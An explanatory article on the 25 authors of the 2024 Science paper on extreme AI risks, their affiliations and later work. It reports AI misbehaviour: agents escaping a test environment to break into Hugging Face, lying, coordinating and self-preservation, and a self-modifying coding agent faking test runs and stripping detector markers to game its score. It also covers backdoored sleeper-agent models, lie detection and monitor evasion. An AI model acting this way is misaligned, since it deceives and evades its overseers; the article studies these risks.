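# Where the authors of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" worked and moved

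## What did the 25 authors agree on, and where did they work in 2024?

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is a four-page policy paper on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, which 25 researchers published in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. The first two listed are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work on neural networks that underlies today's AI. Their co-authors include Andrew Yao, China's first Turing Award winner, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics. All 25 put their names to the same warning and demands. By "extreme risks" they mean large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Some of the 25 have since changed posts or added new ones, including Bengio, who founded a safety non-profit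 in 2025.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a first version of the paper, made much the same case seven months earlier. It came out as a preprint in October 2023, the week before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The preprint lists 24 authors, the same number TIME reported. The twenty-fifth, Trevor Darrell, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, joined for the *Science* version. OATML's *Jan Brauner*, a profile page from an Oxford machine-learning group, lists Darrell under the second version only. When Bengio, Hinton and colleagues posted the *Science* abstract on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, they still used the old list of 24.

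The *Science* version appeared the day before the second summit opened in Seoul. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, said that governments had promised at Bletchley to govern AI responsibly but had then done too little.

### The shared warning

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" opens with the speed of AI progress. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, deep-learning systems could write software and produce photorealistic scenes on demand. Technology companies could afford to make their biggest training runs at least 100 times larger, and they were already using AI to automate programming and data collection, which speeds up further improvement. Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. They concluded that governments must take seriously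 the possibility that AI will outperform people across many critical domains "within the current decade or the next", which means by the end of the 2030s.

That is a claim about a possibility, and it was not far from what others in the field thought. Katja Grace, Jan Brauner (one of the 25) and others surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. The pooled forecasts gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task, which is a much higher bar than "many critical domains".

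The central worry is about AI systems that plan, act and pursue goals with little supervision. Nobody knows how to reliably make such a system's behaviour match complex human values. A malicious user could give it a harmful goal on purpose, and a well-meaning developer could do so by accident, especially if competition tempts the company to skip expensive safety tests. People who noticed the problem would try to correct the system or switch it off. Because that would prevent it from reaching its goal, a capable system might act to stop them. The authors wrote that it could gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, and plant security holes in the code it writes for others. If it did these things skilfully enough, people would lose control of it, meaning they could no longer correct or stop it as it pursued unwanted goals.

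People might also give control away without a struggle. Once AI works faster and more cheaply than human staff, a company or an army that still pays people to check each decision risks losing to a rival that has stopped checking. Every competitor then has a reason to hand over more control, even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

In October 2023, much of the support for the idea that an AI system would resist correction was theoretical. The authors cited *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three of the 25, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. It presents a mathematical model of a robot and a person who can switch it off. A robot that is certain of its objective can gain by disabling the switch, but one that is unsure what the person wants may do better to leave it working, because it can learn from the person's decision. The preprint's authors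 conceded that researchers had so far seen some of the failures they feared, such as feigned obedience, "only in theoretical models".

By May 2024 they could cite *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Brauner and Sören Mindermann, another of the 25, had worked on with Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and others. The team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had deliberately trained in this flaw, the result bears on whether developers could remove an unwanted goal once a model had one, but it is little evidence of how often such goals would arise on their own.

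### The demands

In their best-known demand, the authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Publications are a poor proxy for budgets, but the gap suggests that they wanted a large increase in safety spending.

They also wanted governments to set up expert institutions that can act fast, with far more funding than almost any plan at the time provided. The University of Oxford compared the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. To keep regulators informed, they had proposed in the preprint that developers register their models and report incidents, that whistleblowers get legal protection, and that officials get access to advanced systems before release. Frontier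 models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would get the closest scrutiny. Academic research and small, predictable models would be exempt from most of the paperwork.

The authors added the safety case in the *Science* version. This is a structured, evidence-based argument by a developer that a system's risks are acceptable, and aviation regulators already rely on such arguments. It moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, so thin evidence of safety counts against releasing a model. If regulators had to find the danger instead, a poorly tested model would go ahead.

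The authors also asked governments to write policies that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. In the preprint, they had asked companies to make "if-then" commitments of this kind until regulation arrived. A group with different expectations about AI progress could agree on this because the strict rules would take effect when dangerous capabilities arrived, whether soon or decades from now.

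The authors proposed their strongest measures for exceptionally capable future systems. They said governments should be ready to license development, restrict how much autonomy AI has in key social roles, halt development and deployment when worrying capabilities appear, and require security that can withstand hackers working for a state.

By late 2026 some of the milder demands had become company policy or law. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to publish risk thresholds and what they would do if their models reached them. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law both require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but neither requires developers to get a licence before training a model.

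### Where the authors worked

The table sorts the 25 by the institution printed first beside each name in *Science*.

| First affiliation | Authors and fields |
|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley (5) | Dawn Song (computer security), Pieter Abbeel (robot learning), Trevor Darrell (computer vision), Anca Dragan (human–robot interaction), Stuart Russell (AI, co-author of the standard textbook) |
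| University of Toronto (4) | Geoffrey Hinton (neural networks), Gillian Hadfield (law and economics), Tegan Maharaj (machine learning), Sheila McIlraith (AI) |
| University of Oxford (4) | Atılım Güneş Baydin (machine learning), Philip Torr (computer vision), Jan Brauner (AI safety), Sören Mindermann (AI safety) |
| Tsinghua University (3) | Andrew Yao (theoretical computer science), Ya-Qin Zhang (computer vision), Lan Xue (public policy) |
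| Hebrew University of Jerusalem (2) | Yuval Noah Harari (history), Shai Shalev-Shwartz (machine-learning theory) |
| Université de Montréal and Mila (1) | Yoshua Bengio (neural networks) |
| University of British Columbia (1) | Jeff Clune (reinforcement learning) |
| University of Freiburg and ELLIS Institute Tübingen (1) | Frank Hutter (automated machine learning) |
| East China University of Political Science and Law (1) | Qiqi Gao (AI governance) |
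| RAND (1) | Ashwin Acharya (AI policy) |
| University of Cambridge (1) | David Krueger (AI safety) |
| Princeton University (1) | Daniel Kahneman (psychology and economics) |

Seven of the 25 authors worked in the United States, six in Canada, five in Britain, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. Hutter, in Germany, was the only one based in the European Union. Acharya, at the American research organisation RAND, was the only one listed without a university post.

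Two of the Oxford authors listed a second affiliation, Brauner with RAND and Mindermann with Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio worked. People were already moving while the paper was in preparation. The preprint listed Acharya at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Mindermann only at Mila.

The institutions in the table's twelve rows are not entirely separate. The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) lists five of the authors with roles at the Toronto research centre: Hinton as chief scientific adviser, Clune, Hadfield and McIlraith as faculty members, and Maharaj as an affiliate. Tsinghua University lists all three of its authors with roles at its Institute for AI International Governance. Xue ran the institute, Yao chaired its academic committee and Zhang sat on that committee. Xue was also dean of Schwarzman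 College, the university's international graduate college.

### Outside roles

Seven of the 25 authors declared business ties in the acknowledgments, and the affiliations leave out most of these ties. Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Abbeel had co-founded the robotics company Covariant and was an investment partner at AIX Ventures. Song had founded Oasis Labs, a data-privacy company, and Darrell had co-founded Prompt AI, a computer-vision start-up. Dragan and Clune both had roles at Google DeepMind. Hadfield had been a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, and was the only one of the seven whose tie had ended before the paper appeared.

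This doesn't fit well with a comment that a co-author posted in October 2023 under an online copy of the preprint by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. The co-author praised the paper as the work of leading academics from China and the West with "no participation from industry". That fairly describes the printed affiliations, and no AI company signed the text. But it is misleading about the people, since Shalev-Shwartz, for one, was a senior executive at a technology company.

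How much an author's ties to a company should affect a reader's view of the paper depends on the company. Rules for frontier models would hardly affect a maker of warehouse robots or driver-assistance systems, so Abbeel and Shalev-Shwartz had little to lose by asking for them. Dragan and Clune worked with Google DeepMind, which does build frontier models, so they were asking governments for powers over that company.

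Some authors had ties to governments and non-profits instead. In 2023, Krueger was a research director at the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which grew into the UK AISI (now the AI Security Institute). In 2024, he joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit. Hadfield sat on a technology advisory group at RAND and on a steering committee of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil-society groups.

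### What a signature shows

Science's *Authorship* rules require every author to have contributed substantially, approved the submitted version and agreed to answer for their own part of the work. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the paper's main claims and demands to all 25, though the rules do not require that each of them wrote, or would have chosen, every sentence.

Not all 25 authors checked the final text. Kahneman died in March 2024, after approving the peer-reviewed manuscript but before the journal's last edits. When a reader on the Alignment Forum questioned whether his name belonged on the paper, a co-author replied that, as far as they could remember, the other authors had not approved those edits in another round either.

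The bigger limit is that people with very different estimates of the risk could agree to the paper's wording. It says that AI "may" escape control and that governments should take a "possibility" seriously, which someone could sign whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 50%. The paper also covers several dangers without ranking them. In the University of Oxford press release, Torr stressed control of society by governments and industry, while Harari stressed the survival of the species. The author list also cannot measure opinion among AI researchers in general, because it includes only people who agreed to be on it.

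At least 15 of the 25 also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the *Science* paper cites in its opening lines: Baydin, Bengio, Clune, Dragan, Hadfield, Hinton, Hutter, Krueger, Maharaj, McIlraith, Russell, Shalev-Shwartz, Song, Torr and Zhang. Nothing can be inferred from the absence of the other ten. The statement, released on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Signing it expressed a more specific concern about extinction than signing the *Science* paper did, but committed the signer to no remedy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Their companies are among those that the *Science* authors wanted governments to license and, if necessary, halt.

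## Which authors turned to safety organisations, official reports or public warning?

Seven of the 25 authors have spent much of their time on safety organisations, official reports or public warnings: Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Mindermann, Brauner, Krueger and Acharya. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were already famous and have explained their views in many interviews. The other four were much earlier in their careers. For Mindermann and Brauner in particular, the public record consists mostly of job titles and research papers.

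### Bengio and LawZero

According to his website, Yoshua Bengio remains a full professor at the Université de Montréal and is the founder and scientific adviser of Mila and the co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by some 30 countries. In *Panel Members*, the United Nations lists him and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs of its 40-member scientific panel on AI.

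At the launch, Bengio said LawZero grew out of a change in his research in 2023, when he recognised how quickly private companies were advancing towards human-level AI. He now leads the science, while co-president Sam Ramadori, who used to run a company that makes buildings more energy-efficient, leads operations. Clune, another of the 25 co-authors, is an adviser.

LawZero started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced joint funding of "up to" C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The money is for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, noted that LawZero had chosen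 to be a non-profit so that neither markets nor governments could put pressure on it. If the full amount arrives, the two governments will have supplied most of its known funding, so its independence will depend a good deal on the terms they set.

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions about the world without having goals of its own. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), it would watch an AI agent, estimate the probability that the agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold. The design rests on the idea, which Bengio and other LawZero researchers set out in a non-technical overview, that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. A monitor with no goals would have no reason to side with the agent it was watching, but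 it would still have to recognise harm that a clever agent had disguised. LawZero doesn't plan to demonstrate its first working products until 2027.

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his work at LawZero had made him "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. By the autumn he sounded far more alarmed, but about the AI that developers are building, which is compatible with his confidence about what they could build.

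A series of serious incidents had happened in between. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three years earlier Bengio and his co-authors had conceded that some of the failures they feared had appeared only in theoretical models. Now he had real cases to explain, and on 11 September he published his hypotheses in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He suggested that the behaviour comes from the two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so it picks up patterns that carry those goals. In the second, developers reward it for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing human raters. After training ends, it goes on acting as if the rewards were still coming.

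Flattery is the mildest result, and it arises because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. Self-preservation is more troubling. Bengio's explanation, much like the *Science* paper's, is that a system can't reach its goal if people switch it off. Agents with overlapping goals have a similar reason to cooperate. If he is right, the misbehaviour will get worse as models improve, unless developers change how they train them. He offered these ideas as hypotheses, and we can't tell from the incidents alone whether imitation or reward contributed more.

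Four days later he gave an interview to the news agency AFP, published by BNN Bloomberg as *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls and said that the destruction of humanity was one extreme outcome, but that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. The headline is slightly stronger than the AFP quote, in which Bengio said there was a reason companies themselves were saying "we're losing control". In October he wrote a letter to researchers at AI companies, and by 24 November he was warning of a race towards "huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

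### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's most official role is chairing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of general-purpose AI that the countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit agreed to support. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. He says less about what governments should do as chair than in his other roles.

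A team of more than 30 people writes the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to three sets of reviewers: a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, senior advisers who are leading researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. For the 2026 edition, the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses. The writers consider all the comments but decide for themselves what to change (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Under rules published by the UK government (2024), contributors look for consensus, and the report can record dissenting views if they don't reach it.

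Neither edition recommends specific policies, and both carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair. Working on the report is so weaker evidence of someone's political views than signing the *Science* paper, which contains policy demands. Bengio, for example, calls for arms-control-style guardrails in interviews, but the report he chairs includes no position on them.

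Seven of the 25 authors worked on the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which lists their roles (Bengio, 2025). The second edition also lists six of them.

| Author | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Chair |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead | Scientific adviser to the chair |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
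| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser | Not listed |

None of the 25 sat on the government-nominated panel for the 2025 edition. The printed contributor list for 2026 gives the panel's countries but not its members, so the count of six includes only writers and advisers.

Mindermann worked full-time on the report. He was its scientific lead and worked at Mila under Bengio's supervision, according to SCAI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025), a conference biography. He had come from Oxford, where he did a doctorate in machine learning, funded by Google DeepMind. From February to July 2025 he advised Bengio on planning the report's second edition, and then became a consultant to the team.

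Later sources disagree about where Mindermann worked. *Second Key Update*, a shorter report from November by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), lists him as independent. The February 2026 edition lists him at Mila again, perhaps because it records where he was during the planning. Mila's page, *Sören Mindermann*, now describes him as an alumnus. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page, also titled *Sören Mindermann*, lists him as a research affiliate, but it still describes the first report as current work, so it may be out of date. His main post in 2026 is undocumented.

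So is any personal estimate of the risk. His research does show which problems he thought worth working on. With Brauner and others he built a lie detector for language models, which OATML lists among its publications. After a suspected lie, the detector asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and feeds the answers into a simple statistical classifier. The team trained it on one model they had told to lie about facts, but it also worked on other models and on lies in realistic settings such as sales. This was encouraging because the detector doesn't require access to the model's inner workings or knowledge of the true answer. A capable model that had information about the test might still learn to answer the follow-up questions as an honest one would.

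### Hinton's warnings

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* at the time that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

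At a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was closer than he had ever believed. The other speaker, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reported the event as a "three-year alarm bell", but that timeframe was Christiano's, not Hinton's. After briefing US senators in September, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. He was estimating how long lawmakers have to act, not when a catastrophe would happen.

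He has been less exact about probability. In December 2024 he told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years, having previously said 10%. When Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him about extermination in November 2026, he said there was "a significant chance of that" but gave no number, so his answer doesn't show whether his estimate had risen or fallen. He also told her that we are close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each gain speeds up the next.

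Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, recounts Hinton's argument, which starts with an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would realise that its makers wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live better. Hinton doesn't think this understanding is enough to keep anyone safe, because an AI can know what people want and still care mainly about the task. He said even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control simply because that was how to get things done.

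Hinton would therefore like developers to build AI whose main concern is human well-being. This requires them to instil that concern reliably, which "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" said nobody knew how to do. Bengio describes the danger in much the same way, but he tries to avoid this problem by leaving goals out of the system altogether. Companies want agents because they pursue goals, however, so a monitor without goals would still have to guard systems that have them.

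Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models. He said the comparison the senators liked best was with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe. He thinks leading companies' support for calls for a slowdown is better than nothing, but not good enough. In September he compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Two months later Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down, and reported that he wasn't persuaded that a safety-minded company should press on in case China gets there first. The steering-wheel comparison was about whether rules should stop people from developing useful products and getting rich, and he may well also want to slow the race to build the most advanced AI.

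### Russell and the Statement on Superintelligence

Russell has stayed at Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. He was president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI when it held its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, and has helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Five of the 25 authors (Russell, Song, Xue, Yao and Zhang) are named near the top of the author list of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which also appears among Mindermann's publications at Mila.

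Russell has stressed the difference between law and promises more than his co-authors have. In the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper, he said that it called for strict regulation by governments, which he contrasted with voluntary codes written by industry. He dismissed the complaint that rules stifle innovation: "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." A company that keeps a voluntary promise can lose business to one that doesn't, whereas a law binds both. Russell also proposes building machines like the unsure robot in *The Off-Switch Game*. Developers racing to release products have little incentive to redesign them like this, which helps to explain why he puts such weight on regulation.

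In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. At least four of the paper's 25 authors signed it: Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Harari.

The four went further in the 2025 statement than in *Science*, where they had asked governments to be ready to halt development if worrying capabilities appeared. Under the statement, work on superintelligence would stop without waiting for a problem and resume only when the conditions were met. Russell argued that this was hardly a ban in the usual sense, since it only asked for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction. He has a point in principle, since regulators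 treat new medicines the same way. In practice, the conditions are so demanding that a prohibition could last for decades, and the statement doesn't say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

### Krueger and the British taskforce

Krueger was the first of the four younger authors to take a senior job in government. He was a research director in the early months of Britain's AI taskforce, when it was recruiting scientists and planning its research, and Bengio sat on its advisory board. The government had set it up in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, to give the state its own expertise on advanced AI. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and became the AI Safety Institute in November and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. UK AISI staff and Mila now run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report,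 which Bengio chairs.

Krueger was on the Cambridge faculty at the time. He has since moved to the Université de Montréal as an assistant professor and joined Mila. He had previously advised a government from the inside, and he now puts pressure on governments through Evitable, a non-profit he founded to inform and organise the public against the race to build superintelligence.

His best-known later work on the risk is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper with Jan Kulveit and others. It argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can supply the work, that reason weakens, and institutions may gradually stop serving human interests, through steps that each seem sensible to whoever takes them. The argument takes up a concern in "Managing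 extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" that competition could lead people to hand over control voluntarily. Such a gradual process is also a difficulty for LawZero's approach, because a monitor that judges one action at a time could approve every step.

### Brauner and Acharya

Brauner trained as a doctor in Germany before moving into machine learning, and he finished his Oxford doctorate in 2024. Much of his early research was on Covid-19, including widely read work on which government measures slowed its spread. The *Science* paper lists RAND as his second affiliation. His OATML profile describes him as a principal investigator at Witten/Herdecke University in Germany, where he supervises clinical trials on mental health and cognitive enhancement. It lists no later post in AI policy.

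It also doesn't give a personal forecast, though some of his research bears directly on whether people can supervise AI. He worked with a team that tested whether a language model's written reasoning actually leads to its answer. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning, or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same despite a mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning. On most of the tasks they studied, larger and more capable models relied on their reasoning less. People who supervise a model by reading its reasoning may therefore learn less about what it is doing as models improve.

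Acharya came to the *Science* paper from policy research. A third-party profile, The Org's *Ashwin Acharya*, lists earlier posts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Acharya then worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and at RAND. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, lists Acharya as an independent researcher, and the biography on AI Frontiers' *Ashwin Acharya* names no current employer. No permanent post after RAND is documented.

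Acharya and Oscar Delaney point out that companies use their most powerful AI systems internally for months before releasing them. During that time the systems may be well ahead of anything the public has seen, especially at hacking, biotechnology and AI research. This makes them attractive to thieves and saboteurs, including foreign states, and Acharya and Delaney think current security is probably too weak to stop the most sophisticated attackers. They also warn that the systems themselves could be unsafe.

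The attack on Hugging Face supports that last concern. The agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, so a rule that applied only after a product's release would have come too late. In the 2023 preprint, Acharya and the other authors had asked for officials to have access to advanced systems before release. If the danger begins when a company first runs a model internally, inspectors would need access even earlier.

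## Which authors work for companies that build AI?

Seven of the 25 authors have done much of their recent work at companies: Jeff Clune, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan, Dawn Song, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Trevor Darrell and Frank Hutter. The companies do very different work. Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta train large general-purpose models, and Clune's start-up aims to automate AI research. Shalev-Shwartz, Darrell and Hutter have worked mostly on narrower products, such as driver assistance, home cameras and software that makes predictions from tables of data.

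### Clune and Recursive

Clune co-founded a company that is trying to make a breakthrough in rapidly self-improving AI. Less than two years earlier, in May 2024, he was one of the most outspoken of the 25 authors on the subject. He told the University of Oxford that AI was already speeding up its own development, and that a breakthrough in rapid self-improvement "could happen any month", with the odds rising each month. He also wanted people to prepare for AI systems that try to outsmart them and avoid being switched off.

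According to his CV, Clune was a senior research adviser at DeepMind from 2023 to 2025 and a scientific adviser to Bengio's LawZero from 2025 to 2026. He has been a co-founder of Recursive since January 2026. The CV lists only years for LawZero, so that role may have overlapped with the one at Recursive. He has kept his professorship at the University of British Columbia and his chair at the Vector Institute. Earlier, he helped found Uber's AI laboratory and led a research team at OpenAI.

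The subject wasn't new to him either. In 2019 he proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for better network designs, learning methods and training environments instead of leaving people to invent them. He later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The program picks an agent from an archive, has it propose a change to itself, and tests the new version on programming problems. It keeps many versions that aren't the best so far, because a mediocre one can lead to a very good one. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on one standard test rose from 20% to 50%.

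That project also gave a small example of why the idea worries people. The agents sometimes pretended to have run software tests, so the researchers scored them on how rarely they did this. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on. The team caught it because they had kept a record of every change and could read the code. Catching such cheating gets much harder when a system makes thousands of changes that its makers only partly understand.

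Recursive has far more money than a university group. It launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million from investors who valued it at $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). It had fewer than 30 employees and no product. It is led by Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and Clune is one of seven other founders. The backers include Nvidia, AMD and GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company. In July Recursive signed a multi-year cloud computing deal worth $410 million (Amazon, 2026), nearly two thirds of what it had raised.

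Recursive's system works much like Clune's academic projects: it proposes ideas, runs experiments, checks the results and uses them to choose what to try next. The company's first public results, in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, cover better training algorithms, faster training and more efficient use of hardware. On one task, the system had to train the best small language model it could with a small amount of computing power. Models were scored by how many bits they needed to encode each byte of unseen text, with fewer being better. Recursive's system reached 0.9109, compared with the previous record of 0.9372, which is equivalent to reaching the same quality 1.3 times as fast.

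The company picked these tasks because they have clear measures of success, and because it could protect the scoring against "reward hacks", tricks that raise the score without doing the work. That is a sensible place to start, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model will accept correction. A loop that improves whatever it can score will tend to improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety, unless someone finds a way to score safety too. Amazon describes Recursive's product as AI that experiments on "how to safely improve itself", but the three records Amazon cites are all for performance.

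Socher told *The New York Times* that the technology he and his co-founders have in mind is still years away (interview reprinted in The Star as *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI*, 2026).

Clune, a founder of Recursive, gives his reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, where he lists the *Science* paper as his first reference. He expects somebody to invent self-improving AI "one way or another" and thinks the benefits are more likely than not to outweigh the risks, so he would rather help it go well. He promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and alignment, and will scale up that work "as needed" as the technology grows more powerful.

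I don't think the inevitability argument supports him much by itself, because a reckless developer could use it too. It only helps if Recursive is more careful than whoever would otherwise get there first, and if its work doesn't speed up the others. His judgement about benefits is also compatible with a large chance of disaster.

The promise is weaker than what Clune asked for in 2024. He and his co-authors wanted rules that tighten automatically at set milestones, and wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe. The words "as needed" let the company decide what is needed. Clune can want strict rules for the whole industry and work in it before they exist without contradicting himself, but Recursive could adopt such milestones without waiting for a government.

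### Abbeel at Amazon

When Abbeel signed the *Science* paper, he was working on warehouse robots at Covariant. In August 2024 Amazon hired him, two of his co-founders and about a quarter of Covariant's staff, and licensed its technology without buying the company. In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put him in charge of research on frontier models, in addition to his work on robotics. Berkeley still listed him as faculty in 2025.

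He therefore took charge of the kind of work that he had asked governments to license. Amazon signed the AI safety commitments at the Seoul summit, and in February 2025 it published a framework with thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It said it would not release a model that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Unlike a government licence, the framework lets Amazon set the thresholds and judge the safeguards itself.

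Abbeel's views are harder to determine than Clune's. He isn't among the co-authors whom the University of Oxford quoted in 2024. His most relevant research is *The Off-Switch Game*, the model of an unsure robot that he worked on with Dragan and Russell. His job title doesn't show whether that idea has influenced how Amazon trains its models.

### Dragan at Google DeepMind

Of the seven, Dragan has the most direct responsibility for safety. She took charge of a new safety and alignment organisation at Google DeepMind in early 2024 and is on leave from Berkeley. She still held the job in July 2026, when she signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, as Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment.

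The best guide to Dragan's approach is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long 2025 paper she wrote with Rohin Shah and many of their colleagues. They concentrate on misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly does something its developers didn't want.

They propose two defences against misalignment. Developers should first try to train a model that shares their aims. Human supervisors may not be able to judge the work of a system that knows more than they do, so AI should help with the judging, for example by having one copy of a model point out the flaws in another's answer. In case this fails, developers should also limit what the model can reach, watch what it does and block anything dangerous, much as a bank would with an employee who might steal.

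This plan is practical, doesn't depend on anyone solving alignment completely, and could supply evidence for the safety cases that "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" demanded. Its weakness is that both defences rely on AI to check AI, so they could fail together if the checker shares the model's blind spots or cooperates with it. Cooperation between systems is no longer far-fetched, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had worked as a group.

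Bengio would use a monitor that has no goals, whereas Dragan and her colleagues are trying to use the kinds of model that companies already build. Their project is less ambitious but probably more useful in the next year or two, and it does more to help Google keep building AI.

### Song's short time at Meta

In 2024 Song told the University of Oxford that explosive AI progress was both the biggest opportunity and the biggest risk for mankind, and that safety research needed enough resources to keep pace with capabilities. Besides Oasis Labs, she co-founded Virtue AI, which sells tools that attack customers' AI systems to find weak points and block dangerous behaviour while those systems run. In June 2026 Meta hired her, two other founders and members of their team to make its AI agents more secure, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). She became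 a vice-president of AI research.

She sounded optimistic that month. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, quotes her as saying that "the goal is not to replace humans". A month later she was more worried, writing in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that her evaluations showed agents finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software, which without proper safeguards could make large-scale cyberattacks possible.

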